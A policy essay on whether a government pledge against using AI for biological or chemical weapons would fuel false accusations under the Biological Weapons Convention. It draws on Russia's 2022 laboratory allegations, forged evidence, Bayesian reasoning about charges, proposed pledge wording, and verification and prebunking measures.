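Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model that the company offers in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology tasks, while approved users can get Mythos without them. Another government could reasonably ask who the approved users are, and whether any of them work for a defence ministry. Anthropic might have to refuse to answer to protect its customers, and an accuser could then keep repeating the question.

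The biggest gap in the hostile version is that the card describes what a company's product might do for a customer, which is not evidence that the US government has used the product to develop a weapon. The card therefore does not show a breach of Article I or of a pledge about the government's own conduct. Amodei's proposed ban would narrow this gap because it would also cover what companies let their customers do. An accuser could then present the card as an admission of negligence, but would still need to identify a customer who had actually used the product to develop a weapon.

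An accuser could misrepresent the card today without any pledge. A pledge would let the accuser add that Washington had promised this would not happen. A company that tested its models less carefully, or published less, would give an accuser less to quote.

### Forged evidence and honest false alarms

An accuser that can't find a suspicious document could fabricate one. DiEuliis and colleagues warn that a government could use fabricated or distorted disease data to falsely accuse a rival of breaking the BWC, which could cause a political crisis or help justify military action. Their warning is general and describes no actual case.

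People forged evidence long before AI, as the invented letter about AIDS shows, but AI makes it easier to produce forgeries in bulk and keep their details consistent. A forger could now invent several years of emails between two laboratories, with plausible science and the right names.

Evidence of AI misuse would be especially easy to forge, because much of it would be plain text. Anyone can type out a conversation in which a military scientist asks a model to improve a virus. If the conversation was supposedly with a commercial model, the company that runs it could check its records, but outsiders would have to trust the company. If the scientist supposedly ran a freely available model on a private computer, no company would have records to check.

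Forgeries also help guilty states, because once people know that chat logs can be faked, a government with a real programme can dismiss a genuine one. The investigators in Sverdlovsk had tissue from the victims, but evidence of a programme that existed mostly on computers could be much easier to deny.

A successful campaign of false accusations doesn't seem to require forgery. Russia didn't need forgeries for most of its case in 2022, because it could reinterpret real documents that were already public. Real documents are safer for an accuser, since the accused has to admit they are genuine before explaining them.

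AI could also lead governments into honest mistakes. Vogel's *AI and bio threat assessments* describes how governments could use AI to search scientific papers, purchase records, patents and satellite images for signs of illegal work. But it warns that such systems are poor at inferring intent, which is the main question under Article I. They also can't assess the hands-on skills that mattered in past weapons programmes, and they can invent findings or draw wrong conclusions from data that someone has corrupted.

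Even a very accurate system would raise many false alarms, because weapons laboratories are rare. Suppose it searched 10,000 laboratories, only one of which was making weapons, and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would produce about 100 false alarms for at most one correct warning. The American BioWatch programme, which tries to detect biological attacks on cities, has had a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists reports that naturally occurring microbes often set off its alarms, which damaged trust in the system.

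A government that trusted such a system too much could accuse an innocent state in good faith. A vague AI pledge would make this more likely, because analysts would be searching for AI work on pathogens, which is common, as well as for signs of a weapon.

### Accusers have managed without a pledge

The strongest reason to doubt that a pledge would make much difference is that accusers have made their charges without one. Russia pressed its charges against Ukraine under the BWC alone. Kirillov cited a general American commitment when he complained about RAND, and Medvedev brought AI into his charge about Western laboratories without citing any promise about AI.

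Russia also could hardly accuse the United States more often than it already does. SIPRI found that Russia's allegations continued in every forum on biological weapons in 2023. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* describes the story about Ukraine's laboratories as repeated "countless times to countless audiences". If the United States had made an AI pledge in 2021, Russian officials might have added a paragraph to their speeches, but they would probably have given about as many.

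A pledge that one state makes alone also gives other governments no right to call a consultative meeting or file a complaint with the Security Council. An accuser that wanted a formal procedure would have to use the BWC, where it would still have to argue about purpose.

That argument has some force, but states can make accusations without a forum. The United States, Russia and China have all said they would not carry out nuclear tests, though the treaty banning such tests has never entered into force. In its 2020 compliance report, the State Department nevertheless said that Russia had conducted experiments that produced a nuclear yield, and that activity at a Chinese test site raised concerns. It judged both countries by the American standard for what a moratorium forbids. Both denied wrongdoing, and outsiders had no agreed way to settle the matter. The charges may have been true, but the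 case shows that a state can accuse another of breaking a voluntary pledge based on its own definition of what the pledge forbids.

The State Department example also suggests that a pledge might affect careful accusers more than reckless ones. In 2025 the department wrote only that China was probably capable of using AI for weapons-related work. If China had pledged not to do so, officials preparing the yearly report would have had to consider whether it was keeping the pledge. They might then have asked Beijing for details and called a refusal a concern. Some of those concerns would be justified, and a pledge would be of very little use if nobody asked about it.

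A pledge could also help governments that don't want to take sides, like the 37 in Geneva that neither backed nor rejected Russia's charge. A clear pledge would let such a government question the accuser without declaring anyone guilty or innocent. It could ask which promise the work had broken, what evidence showed it, and whether the accuser had made the same promise and would accept the same questions about its own laboratories.

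This benefit depends on how the pledge is worded. Article I already gives states a standard for judging both sides, but most of those 37 governments did not apply it in public. A pledge that copied Article I and added the word "AI" would give them little new to judge by. A more specific pledge might help, but if it covered the wrong things, it could also make innocent work a breach.

### What a charge should do to an observer's belief

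How much an accusation should change someone's mind depends largely on whether the accuser would have made it even if it were false. The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real country.

An observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has a biological weapons programme. Call this *p*. Let *a* be the chance that the accuser makes a charge if the programme exists, and *b* the chance that it makes one if there is no programme. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new information, gives:

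belief after the charge = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose the accuser would charge a state with probability 0.9 if it has a programme and 0.3 if it doesn't. Among 1,000 such states, 50 have a programme, and the accuser charges 45 of them. It also charges 285 of the 950 that have no programme. So 45 of its 330 charges are true, and a charge should raise the observer's belief that the state has a programme from 5 per cent to 13.6 per cent.

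| How the accuser behaves | *a* | *b* | Belief after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes some baseless charges | 0.9 | 0.3 | 13.6% |
| Makes the charge either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 5% |
| Rarely makes baseless charges, because they are costly | 0.9 | 0.05 | 48.6% |

If a state would make an accusation whether or not it was true, observers learn nothing from it. Researchers who study signalling call a message "cheap talk" if the sender loses nothing by sending it, and such messages can be uninformative when the sender has something to gain by lying. The political scientist James Fearon has distinguished two ways a state can make a signal more credible. It can give something up when it sends the signal, or it can put itself in a position where it will lose something later if it doesn't follow through. Accusers could face the second kind of loss if other states remembered who had made baseless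 accusations and were less willing to believe their next one. Russia lost some credibility over its accusations in 2022, but apparently not enough to stop it from making them.

Even in the last row, the observer should think it slightly more likely than not that no programme exists. Accusations from a careful government justify an investigation well before they are strong enough evidence for a verdict.

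The formula also shows how charges can become more frequent but less convincing. Suppose a pledge gave the accuser so much new material that its chance of making a baseless charge doubled from 0.3 to 0.6. It would then make 615 charges in 1,000 situations, up from 330. But an observer who noticed the change would raise their belief only to 7.3 per cent after hearing a charge.

### Audiences who misjudge the accuser

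Real audiences may not notice the change. Suppose the accuser makes the charge whether or not it is true, but the observer thinks it makes baseless charges only 30 per cent of the time. The observer's belief that the charge is true will rise to 13.6 per cent when it should have stayed at 5. A pledge could encourage this mistake, because an accuser that quotes an official promise and a real company document sounds more selective than one that just repeats a slogan.

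Repetition can do more damage. If the observer hears the charge three times and treats each as a separate report, belief rises to 13.6 per cent, then 32 per cent, then 59 per cent. If the accuser was only repeating itself, the second and third charges should have added almost nothing. Few people do this arithmetic, but many psychology experiments have found a similar effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, sometimes even when it contradicts what they know. The experiments mostly use trivia and short news headlines, so they don't show how much repetition would sway a diplomat with a file of rebuttals.

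The effect of an accusation also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. Someone who already saw a 30 per cent chance that the United States has a secret programme would go to 56 per cent after the same charge that takes the first observer to 13.6 per cent, and neither would have reasoned badly. This may partly explain why governments that heard the same presentations in Geneva reached such different views, although many of them also had alliances to protect.

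The calculation also assumes that the accuser offers no evidence. Accusers normally offer some, and an observer should judge it separately. A charge that identifies a laboratory and a dated record that others can check deserves attention, even if the accuser has a terrible reputation. The calculation also leaves out how much harm a charge does, which does not necessarily depend on how many people believe it.

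### Where a pledge could do the most damage

A pledge would probably add few accusations from Russia, which already makes them. It might add some from governments that have so far been more cautious, and these would include true accusations and honest mistakes. A pledge could also make false accusations either more or less convincing. Governments that pay close attention might find a clear pledge useful for exposing a weak accusation, while people who see only headlines might find "broken AI pledge" more convincing than another story about laboratories. No direct evidence shows which effect would be larger.

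The strongest reason to worry about false accusations is the harm they could do. Zanders notes that American military medical units worked with local scientists in Africa, South America and South East Asia for decades, and that this built trust that survived serious diplomatic quarrels. Joint work on AI and disease would need the same kind of trust. A partner country might put up with accusations about a freezer it owns and can open, but be less willing to answer for a foreign model its scientists can't inspect.

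AI companies and testing groups might also publish less. If governments used each honest result as evidence in a diplomatic dispute, lawyers could advise Anthropic or RAND to release a short reassurance instead of describing how a model performed on questions about weapons. Other governments would then have less information about the risk, and it would be harder to tell a false charge from a true one. This could happen without a pledge, as Kirillov's complaint about RAND suggests, but a pledge that treated testing and weapons work alike would make it more likely.

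## What could make a pledge harder to misuse?

A state can word its pledge so that ordinary research does not look like a breach, and say in advance how it will answer questions. Neither measure would have stopped Russia from making its accusations in 2022. They would mainly help undecided governments see when an accuser had misquoted the pledge or skipped an agreed step. Reforming the BWC could achieve more, but that needs the consent of the states most likely to misuse the treaty.

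### Naming the forbidden purpose

The safest pledge forbids a purpose and takes its definition from existing treaties. The wording below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

1. We will not use AI, or pay or ask anyone else to use it, to develop, produce or deliver biological or chemical weapons, as the treaties that ban them define those weapons. This promise adds to our duties under those treaties and replaces none of them.
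2. We will continue to use AI to detect, prevent and treat disease, and to protect people from biological and chemical attack. We will also test whether AI systems could help someone build a weapon. Before each test, a named office will record its purpose and limits.
3. Any government that doubts our compliance may send us up to 20 written questions at a time, each identifying the work and the evidence. We will reply within 45 days, and say which questions we cannot answer fully and why.

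Because the pledge refers to the treaties, the treaties' purpose test applies, and an accuser would still have to show what the work was for. A pledge with its own definition of a chemical weapon might accidentally ban police from using tear gas, which the chemical weapons treaty allows. The pledge can leave "AI" undefined, because a broad reading of the word does little harm when the forbidden purpose is narrow.

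A hostile reader would probably use the second clause to claim that a government had reserved the right to test AI for building weapons. The full clause shows that this is false, but many people would see only the headline. Leaving the clause out would be worse, because an accuser could then present a study like RAND's as a breach of the first clause. Including it would bring some bad publicity but give the government a much better answer to that accusation.

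A guilty state could exploit the same clause by calling its weapons project a vaccine study and recording a harmless purpose. If a government had paid for the chikungunya project that Anthropic blocked, it could have said the work protected people from disease. The third clause would at least let others ask why the researchers needed a more transmissible virus.

The third clause also has a weakness, because an accuser could quote any partial answer as an admission. But in 2022 Ukraine seems not to have explained why it destroyed documents, and the question is still open. If it had said, for example, that it burned the files to protect its staff, and had listed what they covered, a fair-minded diplomat would have had an explanation to judge.

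### Questions before a public charge

A pledge could require an accuser to raise its questions privately first, by sending legible documents and waiting for a reply before it held a press conference or called a meeting. Russia did neither in 2022. It refused to replace the unreadable copies it had sent, and it asked for a formal meeting sixteen days after its first note. If a neutral office had kept a dated copy of the exchange, Sergei Ryabkov would have found it harder to claim four years later that nobody had answered.

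Private questions also warn a guilty state, which can then hide the evidence. Soviet institutes used the months before the 1991 visits to clean up, and a military laboratory could delete a model in minutes. A government that suspects an active weapons programme may therefore have good reason to ask for an inspection before it asks any questions. The rule of asking privately first suits doubts about paperwork and purpose better than fears of an imminent attack.

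A determined accuser could wait 45 days and then call every answer inadequate. The rules could make this harder by requiring the accuser to say beforehand what kind of answer would satisfy it. For the duplicate cholera strains in Odesa, that might be an inventory, the history of the collection and a plan for destroying the surplus. If an accuser can't describe any acceptable answer, other governments can reasonably doubt that it wants one.

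A fixed list of issues would have helped with another failure in Geneva. Zanders argues that Ukraine and the United States could never adequately address the accusations because Russia kept adding to them. The list could close two weeks before a meeting, and issues raised later would wait for another session unless the accuser could not have known about them earlier.

The accuser could respond by submitting a very long list of points. Russia's dossier eventually ran to more than 300 pages, and nobody can answer that much in a week. So the accuser should also have to name its five most serious points. If those are weak, other governments will have reason to doubt the rest.

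### How much evidence an accuser should need

A government should need less evidence to ask a question than to make a formal complaint. To ask a question, it might have to name a laboratory or project, describe the suspicious activity and supply something others can check. To make a complaint, it should also have to explain why a peaceful purpose is unlikely.

Dmitry Medvedev's claim about 300 laboratories using AI would fail the first test, because he named no laboratory. The Odesa strains would justify a question but not a complaint. The American suspicion about Sverdlovsk would also have passed the first test in 1980, because it concerned a particular city, a military site and a known outbreak. A standard that excluded such suspicions would protect governments that break their pledges.

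The burden falls mainly on states whose evidence is secret. Britain could not have published everything Vladimir Pasechnik told it without helping Soviet officials work out what to hide. It could have shown the material to a few neutral experts in confidence, but everyone else would then have had to trust the experts.

An accuser can follow a rule that requires only genuine documents and still make a false accusation. Russia had many genuine documents, and a false reading of a real document can be more persuasive than a forgery. A complaint therefore also needs to address the purpose of the work it describes.

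In The Trench, Zanders proposed banning reused evidence from repeat complaints. A milder rule would be harder for a guilty state to exploit. It would let the accuser complain again, but require it to mark what was new and respond to the answers it had already received. Most of Russia's submission to the Security Council would then have been visibly old. Russia could still have pointed to a minor addition, such as the spray containers from Kherson, but it would have been clear how little that changed.

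### Keeping the parties out of the judgement

Under the present rules, the accuser and the accused must both agree on the result of a consultative meeting. Zanders calls this a fundamental flaw, but thinks that excluding them from the decision would not be enough to make the process work well. Members would also have to accept decisions by a qualified majority, such as two-thirds, and ideally promise in advance to respect the outcome.

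Lentzos's tally of positions in 2022 shows that the result of a vote could depend on whether abstentions count. Excluding Russia, Ukraine and the United States, 86 members attended. Forty-two rejected Russia's charge and seven gave Russia limited support. If the other members had abstained and abstentions did not count, 86 per cent of the votes would have been for rejection. If the rule had required two-thirds of all members present, the 42 would have fallen well short, at 49 per cent.

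Russia would probably have dismissed either result as a bloc vote, since one statement on behalf of the EU and its partners accounted for most of the 42. Zanders also points out that such a vote gives a collective opinion, not a fact. Russia, Iran and China rejected the findings of the chemical weapons inspectors in Syria even though those findings came from scientific investigations.

The chemical weapons treaty has a better safeguard, because neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in deciding whether an inspection goes ahead. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. If the council later finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it can consider making the accuser pay some of the cost.

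This design makes it hard to block a serious request and gives a reckless accuser something to lose. But no state has used it, so nobody knows how it would work in a dispute between great powers. In biology it would also expose more innocent secrets, because a weapons laboratory and a vaccine plant can use much the same equipment.

Article VI needs a similar separation. Zanders suggests that members may have to decide whether a permanent member of the Security Council can submit its own draft resolution alongside its complaint. A ban would have kept Russia from choosing the investigators, but a friendly member could have submitted the same text for it. To address that, members could agree in advance to bar nationals of the parties to the complaint from any investigating team.

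A state could build part of this into an AI pledge without waiting for the BWC. It could promise to admit three experts chosen by a neutral government from the UN's existing roster, and let the accuser reject a few names. The accuser might still call the panel biased or refuse to take part, but it would then have to explain why it had turned down an investigation into its own accusation.

### Where the Geneva talks stand

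The BWC working group has discussed several of these ideas but has not finally agreed on any. Its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the chair submitted that October, recommends setting up another group to develop a verification system. That group would consider inspections, remote checks, compulsory declarations and a possible new organisation. It would also consider ways to "rapidly and credibly look into allegations", which could provide the independent investigator that Russia's accusation lacked.

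Delegations have revised the text many times since. In August 2026 a Dutch diplomat resolved much of a dispute over what the verification talks may cover, with wording that followed the structure of Article I. The experts would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the diplomat had tried not to prescribe too much of what the experts should discuss. Members accepted the wording provisionally. The day before, they were still arguing about whether any arrangements could be legally binding, and CBW Events does not report that they settled the question.

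The talks on scientific advice have gone further. Members provisionally agreed that a review group would report to them every year and that temporary groups could study particular subjects. The experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Before anyone makes an accusation, a body like this could explain why flu researchers sample birds near borders or what a protein model can do. It could have made some of Russia's weaker arguments harder to use in 2022, though it would not judge accusations.

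Members still disagree about when decisions in the science body should need consensus. At the closing meeting, Russia asked to keep a whole paragraph in brackets over this question, according to a UN transcript. Members had also not decided what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest. Both points matter for disinformation because a government could nominate a loyal scientist and, if enough decisions needed consensus, use that person to hold up advice it disliked.

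By the end of the August session, delegations had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, either formally or in informal talks. They have five negotiating days left, in December. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on transfers of materials and technology among the most contested issues. Some governments want easier access for peaceful work, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme. This dispute has little to do with false accusations, but it could prevent agreement on the whole report.

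The Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the 2022 review conference, warned in August that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which would suit investigations of alleged use. But the Protocol bans only use, so it would not help with an accusation that a laboratory was developing a weapon.

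Even a successful report would not produce quick results. Under the October 2025 draft, the new verification group would report to the review conference after next, expected in 2032. The working group's chair has suggested that members find ways to put some decisions into effect as soon as 2027. They would still need consensus, which has been hard to reach even on simpler matters. According to CBW Events (2025), members limited their December 2025 annual meeting to procedure, although none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke explicitly supported Russia's position.

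### Yearly reports and who reads them

More states now submit confidence-building reports. In 2022, 99 of the 184 members did so. CBW Events (2025) lists 106 reports for 2023, 113 for 2024 (about 60 per cent of the membership) and 101 by August 2025. The earlier count for 2024 was 111, probably because a couple of states filed late.

Besides problems with filing, *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, points to doubts about the reports' accuracy, restricted access to them and a shortage of analysis. Reports that nobody has read are of little use when a country is accused. United Nations staff told members in August 2025 that the forms, which have no questions about AI, had not changed since 2011.

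The October 2025 draft proposed a review of the forms, to begin at the 2027 conference. It also proposed that states report their part in international assistance programmes. This would have answered one of Russia's fairer complaints in 2022, that the American yearly reports left out work abroad.

Russia wants more than that, and has proposed a new form covering military laboratories overseas. Neighbours have a reasonable interest in knowing about such laboratories. But the form would require much more of the United States, which has a unit in Tbilisi, than of a country that keeps its military biology at home. It would also leave out the domestic military laboratories that Russia never opened to visitors in the 1990s. A fairer form would cover every state's military biological work, wherever it takes place.

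An AI section could follow the same principle. Each state could list its defence projects that use AI on dangerous pathogens, with the purpose of each project and the office responsible. States would not need to publish the models or the genetic sequences, which could help a real weapons maker.

Publishing more also gives an accuser more material. Russia drew much of its case from project descriptions that the US embassy and the Kyiv science centre had put online. A long record will inevitably contain mistakes, and an accuser can present each one as a sign of concealment. If 1 per cent of the entries in a 500-entry report contain an error, the accuser will find about five. A dated list of corrections would help only with readers who look at it.

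Secrecy can also backfire. If a government hides an innocent project and a journalist finds it, the secrecy looks like evidence of guilt. Disclosure makes it easier to accuse a state but also easier for the state to answer, so it is most useful where somebody neutral will read the answer. Governments with small missions in Geneva might have to rely on an independent institute to read the states' reports and publish short analyses of them.

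### Visits and access to AI work

A visit lets outsiders check whether a laboratory matches its description. The 2018 visit in Tbilisi did this fairly well, but Russia did not take part and kept making its accusations. To leave less room for such accusations, a host could invite the accuser by name, allow sampling and offer a return visit at short notice. This costs more and exposes more secrets, which is why Pfizer resisted the Russian visitors in the 1990s.

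At an AI laboratory, experts would learn more from records than from inspecting the computers. They could read the instructions that staff gave a model, look at the data used to train it, and compare both with the project's stated purpose. They could do this on site and leave without copies, which would protect some secrets.

An accuser could object that the accused state wrote the records after the accusation. A cryptographic hash would help with this. It is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one letter of the file gives a different code. A laboratory could compute a hash of its logs each month and give it to a neutral body, which would learn nothing useful about the contents. If another state made an accusation two years later, the laboratory could show the relevant log to experts, who would recompute the code and check that it matched the one the neutral body held.

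The match would prove that nobody had altered the log since that month, which would protect an innocent state against a charge of tampering. It would show much less about a careful cheat, because a state planning a weapon could keep false records from the start or run a second model on an unregistered computer. The method would also have been useful in 2022, when nobody could independently confirm what had happened to the Ukrainian files after Russian troops arrived.

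### An AI system to verify the treaty

In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Trump said the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what data the system would use or who would run it. The working group's draft report came out eight days later, and its section on compliance and verification does not mention AI. Under that section, the proposed new group would consider scientific developments that could make new measures possible, so it could discuss the idea.

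Such a system would probably check the yearly reports against purchase records and other data. It might flag a large fermenter that an institute had bought but its government never declared. Analysts could do this themselves, but searching the records of 189 countries would take them far longer. These checks could expose careless omissions and perhaps some deliberate ones.

An AI system could not infer intent from records that would look the same whether or not the work was for a weapon. Suppose two institutes buy the same anthrax strain, freezers and protein software, one to make a vaccine and the other to make a weapon. If those purchases are equally likely in both cases, they can't help even a more powerful model tell which institute is making the weapon. The system would need evidence that differs between the two, such as a test of a spray tank or an order to hide the work. A state with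 a secret programme would try hardest to keep that evidence out of the data.

Getting countries to trust the system would be just as difficult. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept an alarm from a system that an American company had built and could change, and the United States would react the same way to a Chinese one. Publishing the program would let others inspect it, but would also let a cheater practice against it until they could avoid setting off an alarm. Having an international body run it would ease concerns about ownership, but members would have to agree on the data, the threshold for an alarm and who would see the results.

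A government could also misuse the output. It might announce that "the UN's own AI" had flagged a rival's laboratory without mentioning that most flags would be false alarms. To reduce this risk, the body running the system could release only the underlying records, not a score or verdict.

AI would be more useful for jobs whose results people can check without trusting the system. A program could go through a 309-page complaint, find which documents were already online and translate the rest. It might have spotted the Wikipedia images in Russia's Geneva material within minutes. A diplomat could confirm each finding by opening the original page, so it would hardly matter who had built the program.

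### Answering before the charge arrives

A government usually has some warning of a disinformation campaign. Articles attacking the Ukrainian laboratories had circulated for more than eight years before the invasion, so Ukraine and the United States had time to prepare a plain account of the sites, funding and pathogens. Much of this information existed, but it was scattered across embassy pages, working papers and contractors' reports. A short official history with links to the originals would have been easier for a journalist to use in March 2022.

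Zanders ends his 2023 paper with recommendations to the EU on how to uphold the treaty's standards and counter disinformation. Russia accused the EU itself of funding and directing military research in Ukraine. The EU pays for treaty work around the world, so it could require every biological project it funds to have a public explanation, in the local language, before work begins. The same rule would suit joint AI projects.

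Early disclosure can introduce people to a story they would never have heard, and its wording has to survive later scrutiny. "There are no US biolabs in Ukraine" was a poor denial because it sounded false to anyone who knew about the American money. Saying that the United States helps pay for Ukrainian public health laboratories, and explaining what they do, is less dramatic but much harder to use against the speaker.

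Psychologists have tested whether it helps to warn people in advance that someone will try to mislead them. In a 2017 study, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that nearly all climate scientists agree that people are causing global warming. This raised participants' estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. When participants also read a misleading petition against the claim, the gain almost vanished. A general warning beforehand preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed rebuttal of the petition preserved about two-thirds.

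A larger study in 2022, by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, used short videos about common manipulation tricks, such as scapegoating. When the researchers ran some of the videos as YouTube advertisements, viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the tricks. The researchers questioned viewers within a day of the video, so the result is little evidence of what people remembered months later.

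These experiments suggest that a specific warning works better than a general one, but they did not test accusations about weapons laboratories. Their participants were also members of the public, while the people who matter most in Geneva are diplomats acting on instructions from their governments. The effect of a warning also fades, so a government facing a years-long campaign would have to keep repeating the warning.

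Warnings can also make people too suspicious. In 2023 Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments with games that teach players to spot misinformation. They found that players mostly became more likely to call any news item false, without getting better at telling true items from false ones. An audience trained to dismiss every charge about biological weapons would have dismissed the true one about Sverdlovsk. A better warning would describe Russia's trick of taking a real laboratory and claiming without evidence that it was for weapons, along with what evidence of a weapon would look like.
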